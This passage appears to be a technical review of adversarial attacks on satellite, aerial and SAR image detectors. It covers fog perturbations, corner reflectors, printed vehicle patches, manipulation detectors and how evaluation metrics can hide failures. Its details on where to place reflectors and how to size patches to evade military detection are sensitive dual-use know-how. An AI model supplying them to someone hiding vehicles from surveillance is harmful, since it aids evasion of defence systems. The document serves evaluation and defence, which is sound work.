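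Fog that Zhuang and colleagues computed on three classifiers also transferred to five others, fooling them in 51.6% of cases on UC Merced and 83.7% on NWPU-RESISC45. The best pixel-noise method they tried reached 50.6% and 76.3%. They attribute the advantage to the fog's broad structure, which affects features that different networks share. This explanation is plausible for NWPU-RESISC45. On UC Merced, however, the one-point lead comes almost entirely from AlexNet, a 2012 network, and the best noise method did better on the three more modern classifiers. Some of the transferred successes may also be due to the fog itself rather than its computed part.

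FogFool is less robust to JPEG compression than its abstract suggests. At a quality setting of 50, its success rate on ResNet50, a common classifier, fell from 96.6% to 30.1%, only two percentage points above AutoAttack's 28.1%. It did far better against a smoothing filter, with a success rate of 68.3% on another classifier, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack.

All of this took place in software. Nobody can control real fog to within a few grey levels, so FogFool edits the image digitally to make it look foggy. An analyst who suspects this can check the weather report for that place and hour, or look at bands that the attacker may have forgotten to edit. But she is less likely to investigate fog in the first place, which is presumably why the attack imitates it.

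### Bright returns in radar

A physical attack on SAR has to change the echoes rather than the colours. The simplest tool is a corner reflector, made of three metal plates that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. It sends a radar pulse back towards the antenna from a wide range of directions. It appears in the image as a very bright point, often with faint streaks through it because the processing spreads very strong echoes along the rows and columns.

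In 2022 Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested what this does to a detector. Their paper, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square metres. Radar cross section measures how large an object appears to a radar. It depends little on physical size, so a cheap, portable object can obscure things near it.

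The experiment used SAR images of ten types of military vehicle, cut out and pasted onto larger radar backgrounds. The researchers trained a detector to find the vehicles and identify their types, then added the calculated echo of a one-foot reflector to the images. The detector's mean average precision was 57% without reflectors and 32% with one on the centre of each vehicle. It stayed at 57% when the reflectors were at random places in the scene, so bright points confuse the detector only when they are on the vehicle.

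Zhang and colleagues also tried every location in a few images to find where three reflectors would do the most damage. The most damaging arrangement put all three close to a single vehicle. An attacker with a few reflectors would therefore do better to cluster them than scatter them, and an analyst should look for tight clusters.

Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its mAP on vehicles with a reflector at the centre to 56%. This recovery suggests that the reflector is an attack on AI rather than jamming, which destroys or buries the information in the signal so that neither a person nor any software can recover it. Enough of the vehicle's echo remained around the bright point for a better-trained detector to recognise it. The reflector worked because of a gap in the training data. Snow could cause errors for the same reason, but an opponent places a reflector deliberately,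 so it fits the definition of an adversarial example. Using one requires no gradient and no knowledge of the network.

A bigger reflector, or several together, would probably cover the vehicle's echo completely. Zhang and colleagues expect this to work but did not test it. It would be ordinary jamming, as is using transmitters that record a radar's pulses and send back altered copies. These transmitters need to track the radar very accurately, but they can add noise or false objects anywhere in a SAR scene. The results fool people as well as software, so an opponent who has such a transmitter gains little by using a pattern that fools only a neural network.

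Zhang and colleagues conclude that, digital attacks aside, AI does not appear to add a vulnerability to SAR that an opponent would exploit in practice, because reflectors draw attention to the place they are meant to hide and the defender can retrain the detector. That seems right if the detector's developers have thought of reflectors, but otherwise the relevant figure is 32%. The retrained detector was also tested only on the arrangement it had trained on. Because the study used pasted vehicles and calculated echoes, it does not show how a real reflector would behave when the radar views it from different directions.

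In a digital attack on SAR, the attacker adds faint noise to the finished image file, as with a photograph. By 2022 researchers had used this method to fool networks that classify single vehicles in SAR images. These images are naturally grainy, so the noise should be even harder for an analyst to notice than in a photograph.

### Can software recognise what the analyst misses?

Since some of these changes are nearly invisible, an organisation might train a second network to look for them before an image reaches the analyst. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research organisation, tested how well this works. Their benchmark contains authentic overhead images and three kinds of manipulated ones: images altered with generative AI, images with faint pixel-level perturbations,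 and images with adversarial patches. They trained 20 network architectures to tell them apart, including conventional image classifiers, models first trained on satellite data, and vision-language models, which process text as well as pictures.

Networks trained to spot manipulation most often confused authentic images with faintly perturbed ones. Patches and generative changes were generally easier to separate, at least when the test images resembled the training images. The networks therefore tend to have trouble with the same kind of manipulation as human analysts. Van Lier and colleagues may still be right to suggest that faint noise leaves detectable fine detail, but these networks do not reliably detect it.

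Performance also fell on variants of an attack that were not in the training data and on images from other sources. Both are normal in deployment, where the attacker chooses the variant. Zaveri and Maiya warn that a strong benchmark score does not necessarily mean reliable screening in operation. They also kept the classes balanced, while in practice nearly every image is authentic. If one image in 10,000 were manipulated and a screening network wrongly flagged 2% of authentic images, it would raise about 200 false alarms for every manipulated image it screened.

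Generative manipulation differs from the other two kinds because it changes what the picture shows. If someone erases an aircraft from an apron and fills the gap with convincing concrete, a detector that reports no aircraft is correct about the altered picture. A person looking at it will be fooled too. Testing with adversarial patches or noise therefore reveals little about this threat, and public data for studying it are scarce. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype dataset from Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 30 manipulated satellite images and 30 authentic ones. The manipulations include pasted objects and areas filled in by a generative model, and a mask marks the altered pixels in each image. The dataset is a useful start, but with 30 authentic images, a single false alarm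 is a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, which is far too coarse a measure for a system that screens thousands of images a day.

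## What errors do they cause, and how are they counted?

An attack doesn't always cause the error the attacker wanted, as the satellite patch on the helipad showed. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) classifies the consequences of attacks separately from the attacks, because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not match the attacker's intent. NIST has since replaced the report, its first draft taxonomy, but the separation is still useful to testers, who should record what the system did before judging whether the attack achieved its aim.

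### Wrong labels and lower confidence

The easiest error to cause in a classifier is any wrong label. Mei and colleagues found that AutoAttack, with full knowledge of the model, causes this error almost every time on overhead scenes. The attack success rate for this kind of error counts all wrong labels equally. For example, UC Merced, one of the image sets used to test FogFool, has separate categories for dense and medium residential areas, and confusing those two raises the rate as much as labelling a runway "forest".

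Making a classifier give a chosen wrong label is harder than making it give any wrong label, as Czaja and colleagues found with their satellite patches. Tabassi and colleagues also distinguish between forcing inputs in general into a chosen class and forcing one specific input into it. Someone who wants a missile site to pass for a farm needs only the second. Czaja's classifier has 63 categories, so there are 63 × 62 = 3,906 possible pairs of true and false labels. No team can test all of them thoroughly, so testers have to decide which confusions would matter to the mission.

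An attack can also lower the classifier's confidence while leaving the label correct. NIST's example is a stop sign that the model still recognises, but with lower probability. This matters when software uses confidence to decide what a person sees. Suppose a system ranks scenes by its confidence that they contain an airfield, and an analyst opens the top 100. An attack that lowers the confidence for one scene from 0.99 to 0.80 may push it out of the top 100, although the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

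### Missed, invented and misplaced objects

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, measured both missed and false detections in the same experiment. Their attack dims a ship in a radar image by subtracting a computed pattern from its pixels, rather than adding a bright patch. On 100 test images, the share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false detections rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image. In other cases the detector still found the ship, but with much lower confidence.

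The attack raised the detector's overall loss rather than targeting one kind of error, which probably explains the mixture of errors. The experiment was entirely digital, though Zhang, Qin and Wang expect that a jammer could create the same pattern in the real echoes. They did not compare the pattern with plain dimming of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the pattern itself.

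*DisPatch* (2025) provides a purer example of invented objects. It uses APRICOT, a public set of photographs not taken from overhead. Each of the 873 test images contains one printed patch designed to make a detector report something that isn't there. In this test, *DisPatch* counts the patch as a real object when calculating mAP, so a high mAP means the attack worked, the reverse of its usual meaning.

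A detector can put the wrong label on a correct box or miss the object entirely, and *ODPure* (2026), a paper about backdoors in detectors, defines these as separate errors. An analyst who sees a tank labelled "truck" still has a reason to look at it. Published scores often combine the two errors. In the radar experiment by Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a detection counted as correct only if both the box and the vehicle type were right, so readers can't tell from the drop in mAP whether the reflectors hid vehicles or made the detector confuse one type with another.

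*Out-of-the-box* (2025) counts each type of error separately. In one set of attacks that blurred pixels inside the object in everyday photographs, a box disappeared in 17 cases, a prediction changed in 137 and a new box appeared in 428. This is consistent with the earlier point that creating a false detection is easier than hiding an object.

A misplaced box can count as two errors. In a 30-centimetre satellite image, the car covers 15 by 6 pixels. If an attack shifts its box by 6 pixels lengthwise, the box and the car share 54 pixels and together cover 126, so the overlap is 0.43. The usual minimum is 0.5, so the scoring software records a missed car and a false alarm, even though the box is only 1.8 metres out of place. Some of the 102 false boxes in the ship experiment may be misplaced boxes like this one.

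An attack can also make a detector report one object as two, as happened with a Jeep in RAND's drone trial. If the detector covers our car with two boxes, each 7 pixels long, both have an overlap of 0.47 and the software records one miss and two false alarms. If one box is a pixel longer, a difference an analyst would hardly see, its overlap is 0.53 and the software records one correct detection and one false alarm.

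*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which deals with street-level images, sorts failures by where the model draws the bounding box. The model may draw no usable box, draw one around the patch, or draw one that matches neither the patch nor the target. This distinction would also be useful in overhead imagery, because if the patch lies on the ground beside a vehicle, a box around the patch still directs the analyst to the right place.

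### Errors that appear only in video

The overhead video studies described so far score frames one at a time. Such scores can be a poor guide to what happens to a track, as some hypothetical examples show.

Suppose a tracker drops a vehicle after ten consecutive frames without a detection. An attack that hides the vehicle in nine of every ten frames succeeds in 90% of frames but never breaks the track. An attack that hides it for a single run of 15 frames in a 300-frame video succeeds in only 5% of frames but does break the track.

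Zhang and colleagues estimate that even if an attack works in 99% of frames, the detector will still find a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for a clever algorithm to follow it. The figure corresponds to one frame in 100 at 30 frames a second, and it assumes that the attack's failures are evenly spaced. Successive frames look much alike, so the failures may well cluster. An attack that fails for one second and then works for 99 has the same success rate, but the vehicle goes undetected for over a minute and a half.

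Long gaps can also lead to swapped identities. At 60 km/h, a car travels 55 metres in 3.3 seconds. On an empty road, the tracker can still link the next detection to the right car, but in traffic it may link that detection to a different car. If two cars swap identities and both have a correct box in every frame, precision and recall are perfect even though the analyst is following the wrong car. A tester therefore has to count identity switches separately.

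Processing delay is a separate kind of failure because the boxes may all be correct but arrive too late. Tabassi and colleagues class a loss of speed that makes a system unusable as a violation of availability. An attacker could cause one by making the detector produce too many candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so 100 boxes need up to 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 need up to about 50 million. If each frame then takes a tenth of a second to process, one minute of video at 30 frames a second takes three minutes. Testers using stored images would miss the delay unless they timed the processing.

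### Stealth and deception

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two aims an opponent may have in causing these errors. Stealth hides objects so that the system misses them, while deception uses decoys to cause false alarms. These false alarms waste the time of the people who have to check them and may eventually force the defender to ignore the AI system. The study tested only stealth and left deception for later work, so its conclusion that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies is limited to attacks that hide objects.

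Hiding and decoy attacks affect a detector's scores differently. In an invented example, a detector finds 180 of 200 vehicles and draws 10 false boxes. A hiding attack reduces the number of vehicles found to 90, while a decoy attack leaves it at 180 but adds 180 false boxes.

| | Vehicles found | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 180 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hiding attack | 90 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
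| Decoy attack | 180 | 190 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The decoy attack appears to do nothing if we measure only recall, and the hiding attack appears to do very little if we measure only precision. But if people check every detection, decoys can cause misses too. Suppose an analyst has time to check 190 boxes, which is how many the detector produces on a normal day, and the decoy attack raises the total to 370. If she checks them in random order, she can expect to reach about 92 of the vehicles, almost the same number as under the hiding attack. If she starts with the most confident boxes and the decoys score higher than the vehicles, she reaches only 10 vehicles.

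Decoys and hidden vehicles need different remedies. More analysts would solve the decoy problem, but they would help with hidden vehicles only if they also searched the tiles where the detector found nothing. A commander who sees only one score in the test report can't tell whether to arrange for more analysts alone or for a search of those tiles as well.

### How one score hides the failure

The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.92 without an attack, 0.60 under the hiding attack and 0.63 under the decoy attack. With 210 decoys instead of 180, the score under the decoy attack would also be 0.60.

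Mean average precision has the same problem. Software usually calculates average precision with a smoothing rule that assigns to each level of recall the highest precision the detector achieves at that recall or above. If the ten ordinary false boxes always have the lowest scores, the detector starts with an average precision of 0.90. If the 110 vehicles missing under the hiding attack have no box at any threshold, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.45 and the detector reaches no higher recall, so the average precision is 0.45. If every decoy in the decoy attack scores higher than every vehicle, half the boxes are false by the time the threshold is low enough to include all 180 vehicles. The smoothing rule then gives a precision of 0.5 at every recall up to 0.90, so the average precision is again 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45.

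A third attack can give the same result. Suppose 190 of the vehicles are trucks and 10 are missile launchers, and the detector normally finds 90% of each. If the attack hides every launcher but no trucks, average precision stays at 0.90 for trucks and drops to 0 for launchers, so the mean over the two classes is again 0.45. Overall recall falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 because launchers are rare.

mAP can also miss an attack completely, because it depends on how the boxes rank against each other and not on the threshold in use. If an attack lowers every vehicle's score from 0.9 to 0.4, and all the false boxes score below 0.3, the ranking is the same as before and so is mAP. With the threshold at 0.5, the analyst sees no vehicles at all. Decoys that score 0.6 when the vehicles score 0.9 leave mAP unchanged too, but all 180 of them appear on her screen.

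In other cases, mAP exaggerates the damage. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, 2025) show street photographs in which a patch reduces mAP to nearly zero although the detector misses no one completely. It splits a pedestrian's box into several overlapping pieces or draws a box around only the upper body. They argue that a self-driving car would still stop.

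The harm a misplaced box does depends on how the box is used. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of laser scanning, found that some attacked detectors kept the right class but pointed the box in the wrong direction. Route-planning software in a car needs that direction to predict where other vehicles will go. In overhead imagery, a box 1.8 metres off makes no difference to a count of parked vehicles, but it could matter a great deal to a system that supplies coordinates for a weapon.

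### What the other measures leave out

In 2022 there was no agreed set of measures for attacks on detectors. Smith, Muto and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for evaluating adversarial attack patterns*, proposed a suite of measures and an initial standard procedure, and tried the approach on patterns that cause false alarms and patterns that cause misses. More recent work also tends to count each type of error separately. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, from the documentation of a robustness-testing software library, lists measures for hallucinated, vanished and misclassified objects alongside mAP. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses separate rates for hiding and creating objects, and checks whether the boxes are a plausible size. That check should work well on satellite images, because an object's real size can be calculated from the ground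 sample distance. For example, a "truck" 4 pixels long at 30 centimetres per pixel would be 1.2 metres long, which is too short for a truck.

Attack success rate depends on which objects the tester includes. In the hiding example, the detector misses 110 of 200 vehicles, or 55%. It missed 20 of them before the attack, so the attack raises the miss rate by 45 percentage points. Among the 180 vehicles that the detector normally finds, the attack hides 90, or 50%. Suppose that a plain grey patch of the same size hides 30 of those 180, and that the computed patch hides the same 30 plus 60 others. Among the 150 vehicles that the grey patch doesn't hide, the computed patch hides 60, or 40%.

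All four figures describe the same trial, so a report needs to state which one it gives. *AdvScene* (2026) reports an "attack gain" because detectors can miss objects in difficult views even without a patch. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* counts a failure only if the model located the object correctly with a grey patch in place. This isolates the effect of the pattern, but it can leave few images to work with. In one set of street images, one of the models located only 27.6% of its targets with no patch present. The 40% figure also leaves out the 30 vehicles that a plain grey patch hid, even though the commander misses those too.

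Cao and colleagues propose a stricter success rate. An object counts as hidden only if no box touches it, and an image counts as a success if at least one object in it is hidden. The rule suits a car that must not hit anyone, but it would work badly on a full car park seen from above, where a neighbouring car's box might touch a hidden car by one pixel and turn a successful attack into a failure. Counting by image can also inflate the success rate. If a patch hides each car with a probability of only 2%, independently of the others, an image with 50 cars has a 64% chance of counting as a success.

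Objectness reduction measures how far an attack lowers the detector's confidence in a real object. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection in aerial images, uses average confidence as its main measure and adds average precision where false alarms matter. Confidence captures partial effects that a success rate would miss, which helps when comparing patches. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses the highest detection score in each video frame for a similar reason, and compares it with the scores for a blank screen and for random noise. But the size of the reduction is a poor guide to whether the detector misses the object. With a threshold of 0.5, a car whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is still detected, but a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough to hide it. Some detectors have no objectness score, so the measure can't compare them with those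 that do.

Per-class recall is the best of these measures for finding out whether an attack hides the objects that matter most. It would show recall for launchers falling from 0.90 to 0. However, it doesn't count false alarms, and with only ten launchers, each detection changes it by 0.10, so it needs a confidence interval. It also counts a launcher as missed if the system draws a box around it but labels it "truck". A tester can distinguish mislabelled launchers from undetected ones by recalculating recall without considering the labels.

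For most overhead systems, a test would report at least the recall for each class and the number of false boxes per image. Both would be measured at the threshold operators will use, without the attack, with the attack, and with a control patch. The test can also report mAP for comparison with published work.

### When is an error a security breach?

The same missed object can be a nuisance in one system and a security breach in another. *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, a response by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to NIST's first draft taxonomy, illustrates this with a hypothetical model that counts people in video and sometimes misses a person in a winter hat. At a door that requires a badge and a PIN, someone in a hat could slip in behind an authorised person, so the error is a security risk. In a pharmacy that counts its queue to plan staffing, the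 same error makes the count less accurate, which is a robustness problem.

Even if someone in the pharmacy deliberately wears a hat with a pattern computed to fool the model, SEI considers the resulting miscount only a robustness problem, because the shop's security policy protects the customers' identities and not the accuracy of the count. A system is secure or insecure only relative to a policy that states what it must protect. The National Academies committee likewise includes accidental causes such as heavy rain in its definition of "AI corruption", and distinguishes lower precision and recall from a violated security requirement.

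Whether the average or the worst-case error matters for an overhead detector depends on its use. If a company uses it to estimate trade from the number of lorries at a port, missing one lorry in ten is tolerable as long as the rate stays steady, so the company needs a limit on the average error. If a base uses it to alert guards to every vehicle that approaches the fence, one hidden lorry is a breach, whether the cause was a patch or a tarpaulin. The base therefore needs to know how far an attacker can reduce recall for a single vehicle.

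An attacker may also falsify the error count. SEI describes tampering with the benchmark data that an organisation uses to check a working model. This could make a healthy model appear to be getting worse, leading its owner to waste money on retraining, or make a failing model look sound. In an overhead system, deleting the ground-truth boxes of the vehicles that the detector misses would raise its recall to 1.0.

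## Do printed attacks still work when photographed from the air?

Most of the errors described so far came from patterns that researchers pasted into image files. A printed pattern also has to work despite the effects of printing, lighting and distance from the camera. Field trials, in which researchers put a printed patch on or near a real vehicle and film it from above, are expensive and uncommon. *CBA* (2023), which proposes putting the pattern in the background instead of on the target, calls physical attacks on aerial detectors "somewhat scarce".

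Two trials with full-size vehicles, published within a year of each other, had conflicting results. In one, paper patches on car roofs greatly weakened a detector's response from 40 metres up. In the other, patches on a Jeep stopped having any effect once the drone was above about 30 metres. Both trials used footage from low heights, so neither is direct evidence of what would happen in a satellite image.

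### Paper on car roofs, 2021

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had retrained on overhead images of cars. Its mAP on test images was 0.50. They had white-box access and tried two designs. The first was an A0 roof patch (1,189 by 841 millimetres), which covers about an eighth of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The second was a set of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. A driver can park between the strips without altering the car.

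They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres. For each place, they had already computed the patches using several hundred photographs they had taken from the same height. They then printed the patches on coated paper, fitted them to three cars and recorded video at 25 frames a second. The street footage has 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without, and the car park footage has 1,084 with and 1,042 without. The video totals just under five minutes.

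The table gives their main measure, a car's average objectness score with the patch divided by its average score without one. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The first two columns of results come from digital tests, in which they pasted the patches into photographs.

| Place and design | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof patch | 71% | 29% | 20% to 34% |
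| Street, ground strips | 78% | 19% | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, roof patch | 49% | 12% | 21%, 51% and 75% |

In the street, the printed roof patch worked about as well on real cars as in the digital test, whether the cars were moving or parked, in sun or in shade. The car park results varied much more. The patch worked well on a blue car in the shade, moderately on a grey car in the sun and poorly on a white car in the sun. Each car was tested there in only one kind of light, so the trial can't separate the effect of the paint from that of the sunlight. The paper's text gives the largest reduction in score as 85%, but the largest in its results table is 80%.

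If a detector's threshold is 0.5 and a car normally scores 0.9, an attack that leaves 20% of the score (0.18) would make the detector miss the car. At 51% (0.46), the score would fall just below the threshold and the detector would still miss it. At 75% (0.68), the detector would report the car.

Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, so the trial has no printed control patch. This matters most in the car park, where a random pattern left 49% of the score in the digital test, while the printed patches on the grey and white cars left 51% and 75%. The digital and printed figures average the scores in slightly different ways, but these two results are clearly no evidence that the computed pattern did more than cover part of the roof. The same goes for the ground strips that left 75%. The street results for the roof patch are much better evidence, because a random pattern left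 71% there and the printed patches left no more than 34%.

### A Jeep in the desert, 2022

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial that RAND ran on a property in the Californian desert. A drone followed a Jeep Wrangler around the property and recorded 22 videos, with and without patches in the scene. It filmed mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), with some climbs, descents and low passes. The team put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route.

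The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The team had retrained the others on satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, images taken from aircraft with 15-centimetre pixels, and pictures of a military Humvee taken from a low-flying drone. The team optimised the patches to raise the detector's overall training loss, whereas Du and colleagues lowered the objectness score directly.

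In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three retrained models. In the desert, according to Zhang and colleagues, the effect depended heavily on the drone's height. Below about 100 feet, the patches caused the models to misplace the bounding box. Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the models detected the Jeep as usual. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" in their summary, but the low-altitude errors described in the RAND report don't support a claim that strong.

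The digital and physical results are hard to compare. The digital tests used images from the same datasets the models were trained on, while the physical tests took place in a desert that was not in the training data for two of the retrained models. Any loss of effect could come from the printing, the distance, the glare and dust, or the change of scene. The RAND report illustrates the field result with example frames but gives no success rate for it, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluations were qualitative.

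The detectors were also imperfect. None of the retrained models had a "Jeep" category, and the one trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep as a building. Without patches, the models located the Jeep in more than half of the frames, which is a low standard. Hartnett and colleagues chose such models deliberately because they expect many real users to run lightly adapted models in conditions that differ from the training data. That expectation is reasonable, but the choice makes the trial a poor guide to detectors tuned for one site.

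### Why the two trials disagree

Du and colleagues filmed from 131 and 197 feet, both well above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. Height alone can't explain the difference, because the network's input is pixels, and the number of pixels on the patch depends on the lens and sensor as well as the distance. The table shows how many pixels the 2021 designs would cover at different ground sample distances.

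| Width of one pixel | Roof patch, 1.19 × 0.84 m | Ground strip, 3.2 × 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 119 × 84 | 320 × 20 |
| 2 cm | 59 × 42 | 160 × 10 |
| 5 cm | 24 × 17 | 64 × 4 |
| 15 cm | 8 × 6 | 21 × 1.3 |
| 30 cm | 4 × 3 | 11 × 0.7 |

At 2 centimetres per pixel, the roof patch's pattern covers about 2,500 pixels. At 30 centimetres, it covers 11, and each averages the colours of a large part of the patch. The ground strips are narrower than a pixel at that resolution, so they blend into the tarmac on either side.

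A drone camera with a wide lens loses detail quickly as it climbs. With an 84-degree field of view and video 1,920 pixels wide, one pixel covers 2.9 centimetres at 100 feet and 11.4 centimetres at 400 feet. An A0 patch would cover about 42 by 29 pixels at 100 feet and 10 by 7 at 400 feet. These figures fit RAND's finding if RAND used a similar camera. Du and colleagues used a longer lens, so their images would have shown more detail from the same height.

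But images are sometimes resized before they reach the network. In their digital tests, Woo and Lee shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels before running YOLOv3, and they still found a strong effect. If such an image showed 30 metres of ground, each pixel would cover about 12 centimetres, and the roof patch would again be only 10 by 7 pixels. Testers comparing trials therefore have to count the patch's pixels after resizing.

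The attackers' preparation probably matters at least as much. Du and colleagues computed each patch on photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height, and attacked a detector that already worked well there. RAND computed its patches on public datasets and took them to a new place. An attacker could prepare as Du and colleagues did if they knew where a vehicle would park and had both pictures of the spot and a copy of the detector. An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle on the move is in a situation closer to RAND's.

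Zhang and colleagues conclude that an opponent would need patches at least the size of football fields to overcome the distances in a real operation. Judging by the pixel count, this seems too large. To cover 59 by 42 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a patch would have to measure about 18 by 13 metres. A football field is about 110 metres long, so it would span 59 pixels only if each pixel covered 1.9 metres. Their practical conclusion still holds for cars, which can't carry an 18-metre patch, but one could fit on a hangar roof or on the ground around a parked aircraft.

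### How much of the damage comes from the pattern?

Woo and Lee's 2026 paper repeats Du and colleagues' 2021 measurements of printed patches in a side street seen from 40 metres and a car park seen from 60, so it should not be counted as a third field trial. The caption of its results table cites Du and colleagues, all eleven scores are identical to theirs, and the frame totals of 5,225 and 2,126 are exactly the sums of their frames with and without patches. Woo and Lee's abstract also gives the range for printed roof patches as 20% to 34% of the original score, which covers the street but leaves out the weaker car park results of 51% and 75%.

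The useful new evidence comes from a digital test, in which Woo and Lee pasted computed and random patterns of the same size into street images and measured mAP and objectness. Without a patch, the detector's mAP was 56.22%.

| Design | mAP with random pattern | mAP with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 20.01% | 5.98% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.28% | 7.46% |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.65% | 10.85% |

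The computed roof patch lowers mAP by about 50 points, and the random one lowers it by 36. Roughly 72% of the drop therefore comes from putting any busy pattern on the roof. That share is 59% for the three strips and 37% for the two strips. On these figures, the computed pattern causes most of the drop only for the two strips, so Woo and Lee are wrong to conclude the same of the other two designs.

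Their objectness figures support them better. The computed roof patch lowers the average objectness score by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one. The two measures can differ because mAP also depends on false and misplaced boxes. Like Du and colleagues, Woo and Lee found that computing patches with simulated rain, snow and fog weakened them. Those patches were weaker in all six comparisons by objectness, but stronger in all six by mAP.

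In another experiment, they increased the penalty on abrupt colour changes to 16 times its usual weight, which made the strips almost a single colour. These strips still lowered objectness by 47%, more than twice as much as the random control strips did. A random pattern may therefore be too easy to beat, and a control in a well-chosen plain colour would be a harder test.

Woo and Lee also suggest why the ground strips were the best design digitally but not in print. The strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so they have to line up with the car, and a small placement error or a change of viewpoint disturbs that alignment, whereas the roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but there are only two printed results for the strips, both on static cars in sunlight, which isn't enough to confirm it.

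### What a real printer can reproduce

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much an attacker gives up by using only printable colours and shapes. They printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, scanned it and compared the scanned colours with those they had specified. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. The usual non-printability score relies on a generic list of colours, so it is a poor guide to what the attacker's own printer and paper can produce.

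They then computed patches under five levels of restriction, each adding one rule to the level before:

- At the first level, every pixel is free.
- The second removes detail too fine for the camera to resolve at the intended height.
- The third discourages abrupt colour changes.
- The fourth allows only the available inks.
- The fifth also requires the patch to stay close to an ordinary printed design.

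For a patch 1.2 metres wide, going from the first level to the fifth cut the number of values the optimiser could adjust from 196,608 to 378, and the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. These figures come from computer-rendered views of a city and a model that labels every pixel as vehicle or background. The height and angle of the rendered views are known exactly, unlike those of the public photographs in other studies.

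Using real ink colours did not consistently weaken the attack in a test by Shrestha and colleagues. They made two versions of a 2-metre decal that differed only in their colour settings. The version with real inks did better than the one with idealised colours on three of six pixel-labelling models and worse on two of four detectors. Which colours are available seems to matter more than how vivid they are. Three random palettes with the same number of colours, and similar lightness and vividness, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, and nobody has explained the difference.

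The decals had little effect on any of the four detectors, which included YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN. With the decals applied, the detectors missed 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles they normally found, compared with 1.1% to 4.9% for an ordinary printed design of the same size. The computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points.

The estimated effect of the pattern again depends on the control. On the pixel-labelling model that the attackers knew completely, the decal with real inks succeeded in 12.7% of views. The ordinary printed design succeeded in only 0.1%, so the pattern appears to account for nearly all of the effect. But a plain grey square of the same size succeeded in 8.2%, which leaves only 4.5 percentage points attributable to the pattern.

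The results were weak partly because a single decal had to work on every vehicle, from every height and in every position. When the team computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 views, all 24 attacks succeeded, compared with 10 of the same 24 for the shared decal. The single-view patterns are impractical as an attack because no one can reprint a decal for every frame, but they show that the method itself was strong enough. The patches that Du and colleagues printed for one street and one height fall between the two in how specialized they are.

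### What the "physical-world bound" bounds

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal and photographed it, but on two die-cast model vehicles. A one-twentieth scale car at 2 metres fills as many pixels as a full-size car at 40 metres, so a small decal on the model takes up as much of the picture as a large one on a real roof. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with each pair showing the vehicle with and without the decal from the same camera position, and ran the RetinaNet detector on them.

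In 21 of the pairs, the equivalent height fell within the 19 to 63 metres that their simulation covered. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal and all 21 with it. If the decal's true success rate were p, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²¹, which drops to 5% when p is 13.3%. They therefore report 13.3% as the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and if each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35%.

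In the simulation, the attack succeeded in 12.1% of views from nearly overhead. The physical test therefore can't show that printing weakens the attack, because a decal that worked as well as in the simulation could still fail 21 times out of 21. The one success was at an equivalent height below the simulated range, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. That fits the idea that decals work better close up, but it is a single photograph.

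The bound applies to one decal on two model vehicles, photographed indoors and on a driveway from almost directly above. It does not cover a real vehicle outdoors, where the paint, haze, sunlight and aircraft movement would be different. Shrestha and colleagues state this limit and ask readers not to cite the bound as an outdoor result.

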